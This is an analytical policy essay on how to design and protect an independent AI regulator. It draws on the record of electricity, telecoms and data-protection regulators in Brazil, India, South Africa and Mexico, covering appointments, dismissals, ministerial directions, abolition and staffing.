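Cubbin and Stern used fixed effects, a method that compares each country with its own past. Suppose country A has 200 watts of generating capacity per person and country B has 500. A creates a regulator and B doesn't. Ten years later, A has 280 watts and B has 540. A gained 80 watts and B gained 40, so a fixed-effects comparison attributes the extra 40 watts to the regulator. Comparing only the final levels would make the regulator look useless, because B still has much more capacity.

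This method removes the influence of anything about A that stayed the same, such as its geography or legal tradition, but not the influence of other things that changed at the same time. If the government that created the regulator also ended hyperinflation and started paying its debts, investors might have built the power stations for those reasons. Brazil ended hyperinflation in 1994 and opened its first federal regulators three years later. Researchers can control for other reforms if they can measure them, as Cubbin and Stern did for privatisation and competition, but a government's general seriousness about reform is hard to measure.

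Cubbin and Stern observed in 2004 that countries that struggle to keep a central bank independent, such as Argentina and Bulgaria, also struggle to keep utility regulators independent. Both kinds of independence may depend on something deeper, such as politicians' respect for the law. If so, copying a successful regulator's statute would achieve little in a country without that respect.

The causation might also run the other way, with governments creating regulators because they expect investment to rise. Cubbin and Stern tried to correct for this kind of bias, and their result held. Their study is therefore decent evidence that well-governed regulators helped attract power stations, though much weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

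Studies of electricity regulators are much weaker evidence about AI. The benefits they found took more than a decade to build up, which is tolerable when a power station lasts 40 years. An AI regulator that opened in 2027 and took as long would reach its full effect in the late 2030s, when nobody would still be using the systems its first rules were written for. Governments would probably want to judge it much sooner.

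An AI regulator's performance would also be harder to measure than an electricity regulator's. More generating capacity is nearly always good in a country short of power, so studies can use it as a measure. The obvious measure for AI is the number of harmful systems discovered, but that number could rise because the regulator is doing its job. For example, a regulator that starts looking for discriminatory hiring software will find more of it.

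### The agency that overtook a better-designed one

Comparing agencies within one country avoids some of these problems, because the agencies share national laws, a currency and a president. Cohon compared two Brazilian state regulators created in 1997, Agergs in Rio Grande do Sul and Arce in Ceará. Rio Grande do Sul is a fairly prosperous southern state, while Ceará ranked twenty-second of 27 states in income per person. Both agencies could regulate several industries, including gas, transport and sanitation, and could oversee electricity on behalf of the federal regulator, Aneel.

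By 2010 Arce was clearly a stronger agency than Agergs, although Agergs had looked better on paper. Agergs's directors had longer terms, and Correa and colleagues gave it a score of 0.595 in 2005, against 0.523 for Arce. But Arce had well-paid staff, all recruited through competitive examinations, and other states came to it for advice. At Agergs, salaries had not gone up since the 1990s and people kept leaving.

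In *Developing Regulatory Capacity and Authority in the Brazilian States*, Cohon traces the difference to the work each agency did first. Agergs concentrated on roads and transport, partly because the state had just handed several highways to private toll operators. Drivers hated the tolls, and a new governor who had promised to abolish them tried to have the courts strike down the agency's independence. Agergs won twice in the Supreme Court but came out with few allies, and later governors had little reason to give it more money or power.

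Arce began with electricity, which two of its first three directors knew from working at the state power company. In April 2000 it fined the newly privatised power company 6.9 million reais, about 8 percent of that year's profit. It then turned to water, and its inspectors found that the state water company met fewer than a tenth of the quality standards, though the company had certified that it met them all.

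This work was useful to mayors. Voters notice better electricity and water service, and mayors can take some of the credit, but a mayor gets little credit for a highway that runs through dozens of towns. Governors in turn need mayors to help them win votes in state elections. The mayors' support for Arce was soon tested when the state government drew up new water contracts that excluded the agency from inspections. Arce sent mayors an alternative contract, and more than 80 cities signed it, including the state capital, Fortaleza. About 100 signed the government's version. Later governors approved higher salaries, more staff and wider powers for Arce.

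This explanation is persuasive, but others are possible. Cohon had no survey of what mayors thought of either agency, so he had to infer their views from their behaviour. Arce also had stronger legal powers. It could fine companies itself, while Agergs generally had to refer violations to the state prosecutor. Arce also directly received the levy that companies pay to fund their regulator, whereas the state government held Agergs's money and released it as it chose.

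Cohon replies that these flaws were not permanent, since other states amended their laws to strengthen their agencies, and that Agergs failed to win such changes because it lacked allies. This is plausible, but a record fine helped build Arce's reputation, and an agency that has to ask a prosecutor to punish companies will find it harder to build one that way. The case therefore doesn't show that law is unimportant. It may show that a few legal powers matter far more than the rest, and that an average of 83 answers can hide them. Arce outscored Agergs on only one of the four groups of questions, decision tools.

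The index was also misleading about another pair of agencies that Cohon describes. In 2005, Bahia's agency ranked fifth of the 21 and Mato Grosso's ranked fifteenth. By 2010, Bahia's had no permanent staff and had lost its agreement to oversee electricity for Aneel because it wasn't independent enough. Mato Grosso's was active and well funded, and had hired two-thirds of its staff through competitive examinations. Between 2000 and 2010, average power cuts fell from about 40 a year to 22 in Mato Grosso and rose from 10.7 to 11.2 in Bahia, though Bahia's supply was still more reliable. Cohon picked these agencies because their fortunes differed so much, so they can't show how often the index fails. But in both pairs, the agency with the higher 2005 score would have been the wrong one to back.

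An AI regulator could try to copy Arce by starting with harms that voters recognise, such as wrongly refused loans or scams that use cloned voices. But it might come to depend on politicians' gratitude and avoid cases they dislike. Arce did take on a state-owned company, and a new governor then declined to reappoint one of Arce's directors.

Arce's water inspections also suggest what an AI regulator could measure. It could test a random sample of the systems that companies and ministries have certified as compliant, then publish the share that pass. Unlike a count of known harms, that share wouldn't get worse just because the regulator investigated more.

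## Appointing, directing and removing a regulator's leaders

A government can exert a lot of control over a regulator without breaking the law, so the detailed rules on appointments matter. The governor of Ceará acted legally in declining to reappoint one of Arce's directors. A president can also legally appoint a loyalist, leave a seat empty or wait for a troublesome director's term to run out.

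Brazil has one set of rules for all its federal agencies, while in India and South Africa the rules differ from one regulator to the next.

| Regulator | Who chooses members | Term | Who can remove a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's federal agencies | President, with Senate approval | Five years, normally not renewable | Nobody, short of a conviction, a disciplinary finding or a breach of conduct rules |
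| TRAI (Indian telecoms) | Central government | Up to three years | Central government, after a hearing |
| India's state electricity commissions | State government, from two names supplied by a selection committee | Five years, with no second term in the same post | State government, but for misconduct only after an inquiry by the head of the appeals tribunal |
| ICASA (South African communications) | Minister, with the National Assembly's approval | Four years, or five for the chair; renewable | National Assembly, by resolution |
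| NERSA (South African energy) | Minister | Four years part-time or five full-time; renewable | Minister |

On paper Brazil's directors have the best protection of the five. They also have the best-documented history of governments getting round it.

### Who may sit on the board

Brazil's original rules, in *Lei nº 9.986, de 18 de julho de 2000* (Senado Federal, 2000), required a clean reputation, a degree and high standing in the field, which many politicians could claim. *Lei nº 13.848, de 25 de junho de 2019* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2019), which set the current rules, replaced the vague wording with minimum years of experience. For instance, a nominee can qualify with ten years in senior management in the agency's field or four years of teaching or research in it. A much easier route is four years in a fairly senior government post, which need not have been related to the industry. The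 nominee must still have well-known expertise in the field, but the Senate decides what counts.

The 2019 law also bars the president from nominating ministers, party officers, sitting legislators or their close relatives, or anyone who helped to run a party or an election campaign in the previous 36 months. In 2003 and 2005, President Lula gave seats at the petroleum, land transport and water agencies to politicians who had lost elections.

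As of early December 2026, the Senate is considering whether to scrap most of this protection. A bill that the lower house passed in December 2022 would cut the 36 months to 30 days. *Senado adia votação de projeto que facilita nomeações políticas em agências reguladoras* (Abrão, 2026) reports that the Senate's president, Davi Alcolumbre, offered three months as a compromise on 2 December and then postponed the vote. The next day the Senate cancelled its session and postponed the vote again, after some senators had considered abolishing the waiting period, according to *Votação de projeto sobre agências reguladoras é adiado* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026). An earlier article in the same newspaper, *Projeto que permite políticos em agências reguladoras mira acomodar quatro senadores* (2026), reported that the change could provide jobs for four senators who lose their seats in February 2027.

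Supporters of the bill call the present rule discriminatory. One of them, Rogério Carvalho, complained that a banker can go straight to the central bank while someone leaving a party becomes a pariah. He is partly right. Under the 2019 law, four years of running a company in the industry counts as a qualification, and executives don't have to wait if they have sold any stake in the business. The law's appointment rules therefore guard against political capture much more carefully than against industry capture. But that is a reason to make executives wait too, which the bill wouldn't do.

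The outcome matters for AI because the law now covers Brazil's National Data Protection Agency (ANPD), the proposed coordinator of AI regulation. A provisional measure of September 2025 added ANPD to the list of agencies, and Congress made the change permanent in February 2026.

Conflict-of-interest rules written for utilities need rewording before they can work for AI. Brazil bars anyone with a stake in a company in the regulated sector from leading the regulator. This test suits electricity, where it is clear which companies are in the sector. But banks, hospitals and supermarkets all use AI, so a literal reading would exclude almost anyone who owns shares. A narrow reading that covered only AI developers would admit the owner of a company that sells hiring software built on someone else's model. The statute would have to list the kinds of interest that disqualify a candidate.

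### India's retired secretaries

The first chairman of TRAI, India's telecom regulator, was a judge, and the second was a banker. The next six, who served between 2003 and early 2024, all came from the Indian Administrative Service, and their successor had run the state railways. India's central electricity commission began in 1998 under an economist, and its next five chairs all came from the administrative service.

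The law almost guaranteed that TRAI's members would be officials at or near retirement. For most of TRAI's history, a government official could join only after reaching one of the top two ranks of the civil service, which few do until shortly before they retire at 60. Members have to leave TRAI at 65, so the job suits officials who are retiring and hardly anyone else. An engineer of 45 would have to give up a career for three years on government pay. A law passed in December 2023 opened the chair to private executives with at least 30 years' experience, but most of them would have to take a large pay cut.

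Retired officials know how government works and have access to ministers. Some have also been tough on companies. In February 2016, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India, led by former Indian Administrative Service officer R. S. Sharma, banned the kind of pricing behind Facebook's Free Basics, which offered free access to a limited set of websites. It did so despite a huge campaign by Facebook. But the government had little stake in Free Basics, so the case is poor evidence of how a retired official would treat a minister.

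Officials who hope to lead a regulator may change how they behave before they are appointed. A secretary who hopes to chair a regulator at 60 has good reason not to annoy the ministers who will choose the next chair, and may be running the ministry that the regulator should keep at a distance. The revolving door between regulators and companies creates a similar incentive to please a future employer. An AI regulator staffed in this way would probably be competent at procedure, but it would be less likely to investigate a welfare ministry's fraud-detection system that its chair had approved two years earlier.

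### Shortlists and confirmations

A shortlist limits the government's choice. In Indian states, a committee puts forward two names for each seat on the electricity commission. Its members are a retired High Court judge, the head of a central electricity body and the state's chief secretary, its top civil servant. South Africa's National Assembly invites public nominations for ICASA and sends the minister a list with at least one and a half times as many names as there are vacancies. The minister chooses from the list, and the Assembly must approve the choice. Appointments to NERSA do not need the Assembly's approval.

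Brazil's Congress included a public selection process and shortlists of three names in the 2019 law, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed them. A separate bill in the Senate's records also proposed lists of three, on the grounds that parties were packing the agencies.

The Senate must still confirm nominees, but for a long time it rejected almost none. *Uma perspectiva comparada da teoria do domínio presidencial* (Prado, 2016), a translation of a 2010 study, records only two rejections, both of nominees to the petroleum agency, in 2003 and 2005. Neither had much to do with the nominee's fitness. The first nominee had led a corruption investigation that embarrassed a large party, and senators rejected the second because the government had refused to give an allied party a senior post.

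The Senate may also reject few nominees because presidents avoid choosing people it would refuse. Prado thinks this less likely, because the Senate approved several members of Lula's own party. Under Lula's predecessor, Fernando Henrique Cardoso, the seats were part of the bargaining that held the coalition together. One party got four of Anatel's five seats and another got all of Aneel's. Brazil had no rule requiring a balance between parties, whereas the statutes of some American agencies allow at most three of five members from the same party.

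Events in Brazil in late 2026 suggest that Senate confirmation can matter. Lula won re-election in October, but the Senate that takes office in February 2027 will have a right-wing majority. Mori (2026) expected in *As indicações que Lula ainda pode fazer neste mandato* that the Senate's new make-up would affect nominations even before then. Sabóia (2026) reported in *A reunião da base do governo que deve alinhar indicações* that by 24 November the presidency wanted the outgoing Senate to confirm its nominees. The government would have no reason to hurry if it expected the new Senate to approve anyone it nominated.

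### Staggered terms and empty seats

Brazil staggers its directors' terms so that, where possible, one of an agency's five seats comes up each year. This protects an agency from any one president less than it seems to. A president with a four-year term will have chosen a majority of the board by the third year and four of the five directors by the end of the term. A re-elected president can fill all five seats, and Veja's *Reeleito, Lula poderá indicar nomes para todas as cadeiras de agências reguladoras* (2026) makes this point about Lula's new term.

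With ten-year terms, a president could fill only two of the five seats in four years. For an electricity regulator, that might justify bringing in new directors less often. But an AI regulator would end up with directors whose technical knowledge was a decade old, so it probably has to accept shorter terms and protect its independence in other ways. Very short terms are worse, as in India, where members of the Data Protection Board serve for two years and then depend on the government for another two.

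Presidents can disrupt staggered terms by delaying appointments and then filling several seats at once. The 2019 law addresses this by starting each term when the previous one ends, whatever the date of the new appointment. If a seat stays empty for 18 months, the next director has three and a half years left to serve.

A government that dislikes a regulator can weaken it by not nominating anyone to fill vacant board seats. A five-member Brazilian board needs three votes to decide anything. With two seats vacant, the remaining directors must all agree, and with three vacant the agency can't act. *Governance in Regulatory Agencies*, which draws on rulings by Brazil's federal audit court in 2011 and 2015, looks for an appointment rule that would stop governments from deliberately weakening agencies this way.

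Since 2019, Brazil has used temporary substitutes to fill vacancies on its agencies' boards. Each board proposes names from the agency's senior staff, and the president picks three to fill any gaps. If the president picks nobody by the end of January of the following year, the agency's longest-serving superintendent steps in. A substitute can serve for at most 180 days in a row before the next one takes over. This keeps the agency working, but it doesn't make the substitute independent. The head of the agencies' staff union, quoted by the Brazilian news site Congresso em Foco, pointed out that after six months substitutes return to their old jobs, under the directors they had just been arguing with as equals. He said that 40 percent of directors' posts were vacant or held by substitutes at the time.

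The position in late 2026 is similar. *Governo quer preencher 33 vagas em órgãos regulatórios* (Couto, 2026) reports that a government leader in Congress says he wants to fill 33 vacancies in regulatory bodies by 17 December. Of these, 24 are in the agencies, which have at most 60 seats in total, so at least two-fifths of the agencies' seats lack a permanent director. Bolsonaro's appointees had held 23 of the 24.

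In Brazil, the Senate as well as the president can delay the appointment of agency directors. During the pandemic, Alcolumbre, then in an earlier term as Senate president, wouldn't schedule confirmation votes in remote sessions because the law requires them to be secret, according to Congresso em Foco's *Agências reguladoras têm rodízio de diretores e temem perda de autonomia*. In December 2024 Lula sent the Senate 14 names for eight agencies, according to Congresso em Foco. The Senate didn't vote on one nomination to the water agency, recorded in Senado Federal's *Mensagem (SF) n° 95, de 2024* (2024), until 19 August 2025, at least seven months after receiving it.

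India's electricity law requires governments to start looking for a successor six months before a term ends, but they sometimes still fail to appoint one. In 2023 the elected government of Delhi and the centrally appointed lieutenant governor could not agree on a chair for Delhi's electricity commission. The Supreme Court eventually appointed a retired judge to fill the post temporarily.

A law could let directors stay until their successors arrive, which removes the reward for delaying appointments. But a director whose term has expired has less security than before, because they can lose the job whenever the president nominates a successor. A better default would give the seat to the top name on a public shortlist if the president nominated nobody within, say, 90 days, so that a government that stalled would lose its influence over the appointment.

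### Dismissal and the next job

Until 2000, a Brazilian president could freely dismiss Aneel's directors during their first four months. A law passed that year ended this power but let each agency's statute add grounds for dismissal. A bill in the Senado Federal records, which proposed lists of three candidates, described that clause as an open door to weaker independence. The 2019 law repealed it. Directors now lose office only if they resign, receive a final ruling against them in court or in a disciplinary proceeding, or break conduct rules such as the ban on outside consultancy.

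A government can get around protections against dismissal by making a director's life unpleasant enough that they resign. Luiz Guilherme Schymura, president of Brazil's telecoms regulator, Anatel, left under government pressure in January 2004, the year after the agency defied the government over telephone prices.

A Brazilian director must stay out of the regulated sector for six months after leaving office, on full pay. In the earlier example of an official tempted by a company job, a ban of that length would lower the value of leniency only from 720,000 to 648,000. Former members of India's electricity commissions must wait two years before taking any commercial job and can't represent clients before the commissions. For AI, a ban covering the regulated sector would again be either far too broad or full of loopholes. A ban on working for any company whose systems the official had assessed,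 or for its suppliers, would be easier to enforce.

Former regulators may also take jobs from ministers. TRAI's statute used to bar its former members permanently from government employment, which was a sensible way to stop them from courting ministers. In May 2014 Narendra Modi wanted Nripendra Misra, who had chaired TRAI until 2009, as his principal secretary. Within days of taking office, the new government issued an ordinance, a temporary law that needs no prior vote in parliament, to allow the appointment. Former members now have to wait two years unless the government permits them to start sooner, so the rule offers little protection when the government itself wants to hire them.

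### Why American-style protections failed in Brazil

Brazil took most of these protections from the United States. Prado (2021) concluded in *The Challenges and Risks of Creating Independent Regulatory Agencies* that the protections had not kept politics out of the Brazilian agencies.

The sharing out of seats under Cardoso is one of her episodes. Another began in February 2003, soon after Lula first took office, when the government decided that the agencies were too independent. In March it set up a committee to draft a bill to restructure them. Anatel and Aneel were then deciding how far telephone and electricity prices should rise, and the government wanted increases that departed from the formulas in existing laws and contracts. From March to September the agencies worked under the threat that the bill might go to Congress at any moment. Aneel adopted the government's price proposal,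 but Anatel refused. Once both had decided, officials attacked the agencies less often and less fiercely.

The timing suggests but doesn't prove that the bill was partly a threat. Prado says one reason Anatel could hold out was that the government was divided. The communications minister wanted a smaller increase in telephone prices, and the finance minister strongly opposed him. Anatel may also have started from a better position, because the legal guarantees are stronger in telecoms than in electricity. Prado (2012), in *Implementing independent regulatory agencies in Brazil*, says this difference may be because officials resisted reform more in the electricity sector.

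Her explanation of the general pattern starts with who has power over agencies. In the American theory that she tests, Congress controls agencies through their budgets, confirmations and the threat of new laws. In Brazil the president holds all of these powers. Only the president can propose laws on the organisation of agencies or the pay of their staff. Presidents wrote 86 percent of the laws that Brazil had passed since 1988, and Congress approved 78 percent of the bills they sent. The president can also cut an agency's spending by decree after Congress has voted for it. Presidents are blamed for electricity prices, which gives them a motive to use these powers. A director who opposes the president can therefore expect trouble, even with statutory guarantees.

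A country that copies another's appointment rules does not also get the balance of power that made them work. *Regulating the Regulator*, a study of the 2003 proposal with Anatel as its case, adds that the president's restraint depends on how much interference would damage credibility. That damage would be smaller with an AI regulator, which has fewer investors to reassure.

Prado found signs that presidents were pursuing short-term political aims, but no conclusive evidence that their influence had made regulation worse.

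### Instructions from the minister

A government that can't freely appoint or dismiss a regulator's leaders may still be able to tell them what to do through a policy direction, which is a formal instruction on general policy from a minister or council of ministers. In principle, this lets elected politicians set the goals while the regulator decides individual cases. Brazil's government has proposed a council of ministers on AI with this kind of steering role.

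In India, the government's power to direct a regulator depends on the wording of the law. TRAI, the telecom regulator, is "bound" by the central government's written directions on questions of policy, while electricity commissions must be "guided" by policy directions that involve the public interest. In both cases the government has the final say on whether a question is one of policy, so it decides whether its own directions are lawful.

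In 2023 Kerala's state electricity commission refused to approve contracts for 465 megawatts of power because the bidding had been irregular. The state government then issued a policy direction in favour of the contracts, and the commission approved them, even though a direction about a handful of named contracts is hard to describe as general policy. The national appeals tribunal overturned the approval in 2024.

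A different clause in the same electricity law works better. A state government that wants some consumers to pay less than the commission's tariff must pay the subsidy in advance. If it doesn't, its instruction has no effect. Ministers can still give farmers cheap power, but they have to find the money and defend the spending in the budget. An AI statute could similarly require a minister who exempts a system from testing to sign a published order and accept liability for any harm.

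South African law is stricter about what a direction may cover. The communications minister can't use one to grant or revoke a particular licence, and ICASA must "consider" directions, which leaves it room to disagree. In December 2025 the minister, Solly Malatsi, directed ICASA to consider an alternative to its rule that companies seeking a network licence be at least 30 percent owned by people from groups that apartheid had disadvantaged. Under the alternative, companies could invest in areas such as skills and local suppliers instead of selling shares, an option the government's broader empowerment policy already allowed. Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, would not sell a stake.

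Malatsi's direction was general in form, and other multinationals could benefit from it. Critics in parliament saw it as a rule made for one company and argued that only a change in the law could relax the 30 percent requirement. Both descriptions of the direction are fair. An AI regulator should expect many like it, because when only a few companies lead a market, almost any general policy about them will have an obvious beneficiary. Publishing a draft for comment, as Malatsi did from May 2025, at least lets everyone see who the beneficiary is.

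### Replacing the regulator

Protection against dismissal does little for a regulator's leaders if the government can abolish their posts, as happened in India in January 2000. Members of the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) had five-year terms, and the government could remove one for abuse of office only after a Supreme Court inquiry. TRAI had spent three years in dispute with the telecoms department, which made policy and ran most of the telephone network. The government bypassed the removal process by issuing an ordinance that dissolved the authority and reconstituted it with new members, shorter terms and no role for the Supreme Court in removals.

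The overhaul also did some good. It moved disputes to a separate tribunal, which could hear cases against the government as well as companies, and it required the government to ask for TRAI's advice before issuing new kinds of licence. The law did need repair, because the courts had ruled that the old TRAI had little power over the government as licensor. But none of these changes required the government to cut the members' terms short, and their successors will have noticed that it did so anyway.

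TRAI rested on an ordinary statute, whereas reforms in 2013 and 2014 gave constitutional autonomy to Mexico's telecoms regulator (IFT), competition commission (Cofece) and transparency institute (INAI), which also enforced data protection. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who took office in 2018, regarded such bodies as expensive and friendly to private interests. He lacked the Senate votes to abolish them, so he kept seats vacant instead. In March 2023 he vetoed two appointments to INAI, leaving it with four of its seven members when it needed five to make decisions. It could not hold valid meetings until August, when the Supreme Court let it work with four.

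His party and its allies won far larger majorities in June 2024. That November Congress voted to abolish seven bodies, the state legislatures quickly agreed, and the amendment took effect in December under his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum. The replacements followed in 2025:

| Abolished body | Replacement | Position |
|---|---|---|
| INAI (transparency and data protection) | Anti-corruption ministry, with a subordinate office called Transparency for the People | Inside a ministry |
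| IFT (telecoms) | Telecommunications Regulatory Commission | Five commissioners, inside the government's digital agency |
| Cofece (competition) | National Antimonopoly Commission | Five commissioners and its own legal identity, attached to the economy ministry |

The government argued that the old bodies duplicated the work of ministries and that closing them would save money. Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada contains commitments on competition and telecoms regulation, and legislators softened the original plan, which would have put those functions directly into ministries. Transparency had no comparable foreign backing, and INAI's work went to a minister, who now oversees how the government itself handles citizens' data.

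An AI regulator that protects people from governments as well as companies would resemble INAI more than Cofece and, like INAI, would have few powerful allies.

### Should ministers have the last word?

Lula's vice-president, José Alencar, objected to the agencies' power on democratic grounds. "We were elected and those people have more power than we do," he said, as quoted in Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian research magazine. The objection has force because voters can remove a government that mishandles AI but not a board with fixed terms. Prado adds that Brazil's constitution puts the whole administration under the president, who can hardly govern if every agency acts on its own. Supporters of presidential control also argue that unsupervised agencies are too easily captured by the companies they regulate.

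Brazil's aviation agency, Anac, illustrates an objection to protecting a regulator's leaders from dismissal. In July 2007, during a long crisis in air travel, an airliner crashed at São Paulo, killing 199 people. Many Brazilians wanted the agency's leaders gone, but the government had no power to dismiss them. The directors resigned over the following months, under heavy pressure.

Maílson da Nóbrega, a former finance minister, replied to Alencar that agencies exist to limit politicians' discretion "for their own good and for the good of the country". This is the commitment argument again. It leaves elected politicians in charge because they write the law and can still change the policy, but only in public and through parliament.

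It is hard to settle which decisions belong to politicians and which to the regulator. High electricity prices feed inflation and hurt the poor, so a president who wants them lower may be acting cynically or doing the job properly. Prado doubts that anyone can clearly separate political decisions from technical ones. AI raises many such borderline cases. Elected politicians should decide whether police may use facial recognition at all, but the regulator should decide, without the police minister's involvement, whether a particular system misidentifies black women too often to meet the legal standard.

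This suggests that ministers could reasonably set general policy through written, published directions that apply to future cases. A court would decide any dispute over whether a direction was general. Ministers would have no say in individual investigations, especially those into their own departments. To deal with failures like the one Anac's critics alleged, parliament could, by a large majority, remove a director for proven incompetence. In South Africa, the National Assembly decides whether to remove ICASA's members, and members of the Information Regulator have similar protection.

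### What a determined government can't easily undo

Protections differ mostly in what a government has to do to defeat them. The weakest is an appointment rule that needs the president to act, because the president can defeat it by doing nothing. Fixed terms and limits on dismissal are stronger, and they stop a minister from sacking someone on impulse. But a government that can pass a law can override them, and in India an ordinance was enough. The American model that Brazil copied is also under pressure. Phillips reports in *America Needs Independent Regulators* that President Donald Trump, in his second term, has dismissed or tried to dismiss officials at several independent agencies and has told such agencies to send draft rules to the White House. Jamison (2026) reports in *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* that some agency heads now openly question whether they are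 independent at all, despite what their statutes provide.

Constitutional status does help protect a regulator, as Mexico shows even though its autonomous bodies were eventually abolished. López Obrador attacked them for most of his six years and could not close them. They were abolished only when a single coalition controlled two-thirds of Congress and most state legislatures. No party in Brazil or South Africa is close to that strength today, and India's government would need opposition votes to reach it. In each of these three countries, a constitutional AI regulator would probably outlast several hostile governments.

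Constitutional protection is hard to obtain because a government would need the same large majority to create it as to remove it. South Africa's constitution already requires an independent regulator, but only for broadcasting, and ICASA's other work is based on ordinary law. It would be unwise to fix an AI regulator's design in a constitution before anyone knows which design works. A short clause guaranteeing that an independent body will oversee automated decisions by the state might be enough, with the details left to statute, though even that would not have filled INAI's empty seats.

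The most useful protections for a government designing an AI regulator in 2027 are a public shortlist of candidates, a deadline after which someone else makes the appointment, and a rule that sitting members finish their terms if parliament reorganises the agency. A later government could repeal all of them, but it would have to do so openly, whereas failing to make an appointment attracts very little attention.

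## Hiring and keeping expert staff

Well-protected leaders can't do much if none of their staff can check a company's claims. Kessides, Noll and Benjamin (2010), in *Regionalising Infrastructure Reform in Developing Countries*, argue that the main difficulty is finding staff who can do the technical analysis and will stay after the commissioners leave. Finding a few competent commissioners is easier, because they need only a broad grasp of the issues. The regulated companies want the same technical staff, and in AI they can often pay more.

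A government can recruit staff by examination into a permanent career, borrow officials from ministries (secondment), hire people on fixed-term contracts, or pay outside experts for particular jobs. Each method has typical strengths and weaknesses:

| | Permanent career | Secondment | Fixed-term contract | Outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Public examination; slow | Loan from a ministry; quick | Advertised post; fairly quick | Hired for a test, an opinion or a panel |
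| Pay | Fixed scale | Usually civil-service rates | Can be nearer market rates | Fee for each job |
| Loyalty | Mostly to the regulator | Partly to the ministry they will return to | Partly to the next employer | Mostly to their main employer |
| Expertise | Strong on the industry and procedure, but can date | Strong on government, rarely technical | Up to date | The most specialised |
| Main capture risk | Later jobs, shared outlook | Pressure from ministers | Hopes of renewal or a company job | Money from the companies |

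### Who has to be on the payroll

Suppose a bank uses an automatic filter that rejects 40 percent of black loan applicants and 10 percent of white ones, then uses software that approves 60 percent of the remaining applicants in each group. The bank tests only the second step and reports equal approval rates, but overall it approves 36 percent of black applicants and 54 percent of white ones. Catching this takes someone with a knowledge of statistics and some suspicion, but not the ability to build a large language model.

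An AI regulator needs a small in-house technical group that can rerun a company's test, or at least judge whether someone else's test measures the right thing. If it contracts out all its technical judgement, it will depend on its contractors much as it would otherwise have depended on the companies. It also needs inspectors who know how a bank or hospital works and which records to demand before they disappear, and lawyers who can turn a finding into an order that survives an appeal.

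The regulator can outsource plenty of work, including tests that need a lot of computing power and questions about rare specialisms such as medical imaging. But its own staff should decide what to investigate and whether the evidence is good enough to act on.

### A permanent career

Brazil's federal agencies hire their career technical staff by public examination. Officials hired this way don't owe their jobs to a patron and are hard to dismiss, so they can refuse improper orders. They also stay long enough to learn the industry.

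The pay is good by Brazilian standards. Since April 2026, specialists have earned from R$17,726 a month on entry to R$29,120 at the top of a 20-step scale, according to Diário Oficial da União (2026), the official gazette. Both figures are 8 percent higher than in January 2025.

Pay on the scale rises too slowly and does not vary by field. The top step, R$29,120 a month, is only 64 percent more than the first, and a specialist in data protection earns the same as one in film or river transport. That maximum may be high enough to keep most inspectors and many lawyers. It is much less likely to keep an engineer who can evaluate AI models, since she can work remotely for a foreign company that pays in dollars.

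One option is to let staff earn money elsewhere. According to a management ministry document from August 2025 in the records of the Câmara dos Deputados, the government side of a working group on the agencies thought this feasible. The law would have to change to let career staff do private work that creates no conflict of interest. An electricity specialist could probably find such work easily, but an AI specialist would struggle because almost any business that wanted her advice might one day use a system she had to inspect. A pay supplement for scarce technical skills would be safer, though her colleagues would resent it.

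A permanent career also depends on regular hiring, which the agencies don't control. RedeGN reported that in one federal hiring round, the petroleum regulator ANP asked for 119 posts and received permission for none. A finance or management ministry can thus weaken a regulator by not acting on its hiring requests, much as a president can by not nominating directors.

### What happened to Brazil's agencies

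*Can Regulators Do More with Less?* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) reports a study of Brazil's 11 federal regulatory agencies from 2015 to 2024. Researchers at FGV, a Brazilian university, used the agencies' annual management reports and the Senate's budget data. Over the period, the agencies' combined staff fell about 15 percent, from 11,175 to 9,483, and their spending fell almost 30 percent after inflation, from R$7.0 billion to R$4.9 billion. The share of legally authorised posts that were vacant rose from 21.3 percent to a peak of 28.9 percent in 2023, then dipped to 28.7 percent in 2024.

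| Agency | Change in staff | Change in real spending | Vacancy rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANM (mining) | −33.5% | −11.5% | 65.5% |
| ANTT (land transport) | −15.7% | −52.8% | 42.6% |
| Anac (aviation) | −8.3% | −23.5% | 28.8% |
| Aneel (electricity) | −14.5% | −17.3% | 26.1% |
| Antaq (water transport) | −17.2% | −6.7% | 25.5% |
| Anatel (telecoms) | −14.6% | −11.5% | 24.3% |
| Ancine (film) | −6.6% | −35.1% | 11.1% |
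| ANS (health insurance) | −19.5% | −24.7% | 9.8% |
| Anvisa (health surveillance) | −26.2% | −27.2% | 7.8% |
| ANA (water and sanitation) | +24.4% | −31.0% | 7.6% |
| ANP (oil and gas) | +4.9% | −44.0% | 4.1% |

Before the hiring cycle that began in 2024, the last broad recruitment for the technical careers was in 2008. People retired and nobody replaced them. Sixteen years is a long gap for any regulator, but it would be far worse for one that oversees AI. The design behind today's large language models dates from 2017, so staff hired in 2008 could not have studied it at university before they joined.

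Meanwhile, Congress gave the agencies new duties, such as sanitation for ANA, and required them to analyse the likely effects of their rules and consult more widely.

The cuts also left the remaining staff with fewer resources. Pay is hard to reduce quickly, so it took up a growing share of smaller budgets, reaching 46.6 percent across the agencies in 2024. At ANP, the share rose from 32.8 to 52.9 percent. ANP had more staff than in 2015 but much less money for inspections, laboratories and computers. In June 2025, Aneel warned that continued spending restrictions could force it to suspend inspections and training for new staff.

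Vacancy rates are a poor measure of how many people an agency needs. Anvisa lost a quarter of its staff, yet its vacancy rate in 2024 was only 7.8 percent. The rate compares staff with the number of posts set in law, and most of those numbers are more than 20 years old. *Avaliação da Estrutura, Gestão e Resultados da Aneel, ANP, Aneel E ANM* (2025), an audit of four agencies that the federal audit court (TCU) presented in July, reported a critical staff shortage compared with 2015 but found no specific studies of how many staff they needed.

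The FGV study measures capacity rather than regulatory results, so it can't show that Brazilians got worse electricity or less safe flights. The audit court's figures on how many planned regulatory projects each agency finished are a little closer to results. The mining agency, ANM, completed 10 of 50 in 2022–23, which fits its extreme staff shortage. Anatel completed 27 of 32 in 2023–24 with about a quarter of its posts empty. But ANP, with hardly any vacancies, completed only 23 of 82 in 2022–23. Agencies decide how ambitious their plans are, and ANP's budget had fallen steeply, so empty posts are at most part of the explanation.

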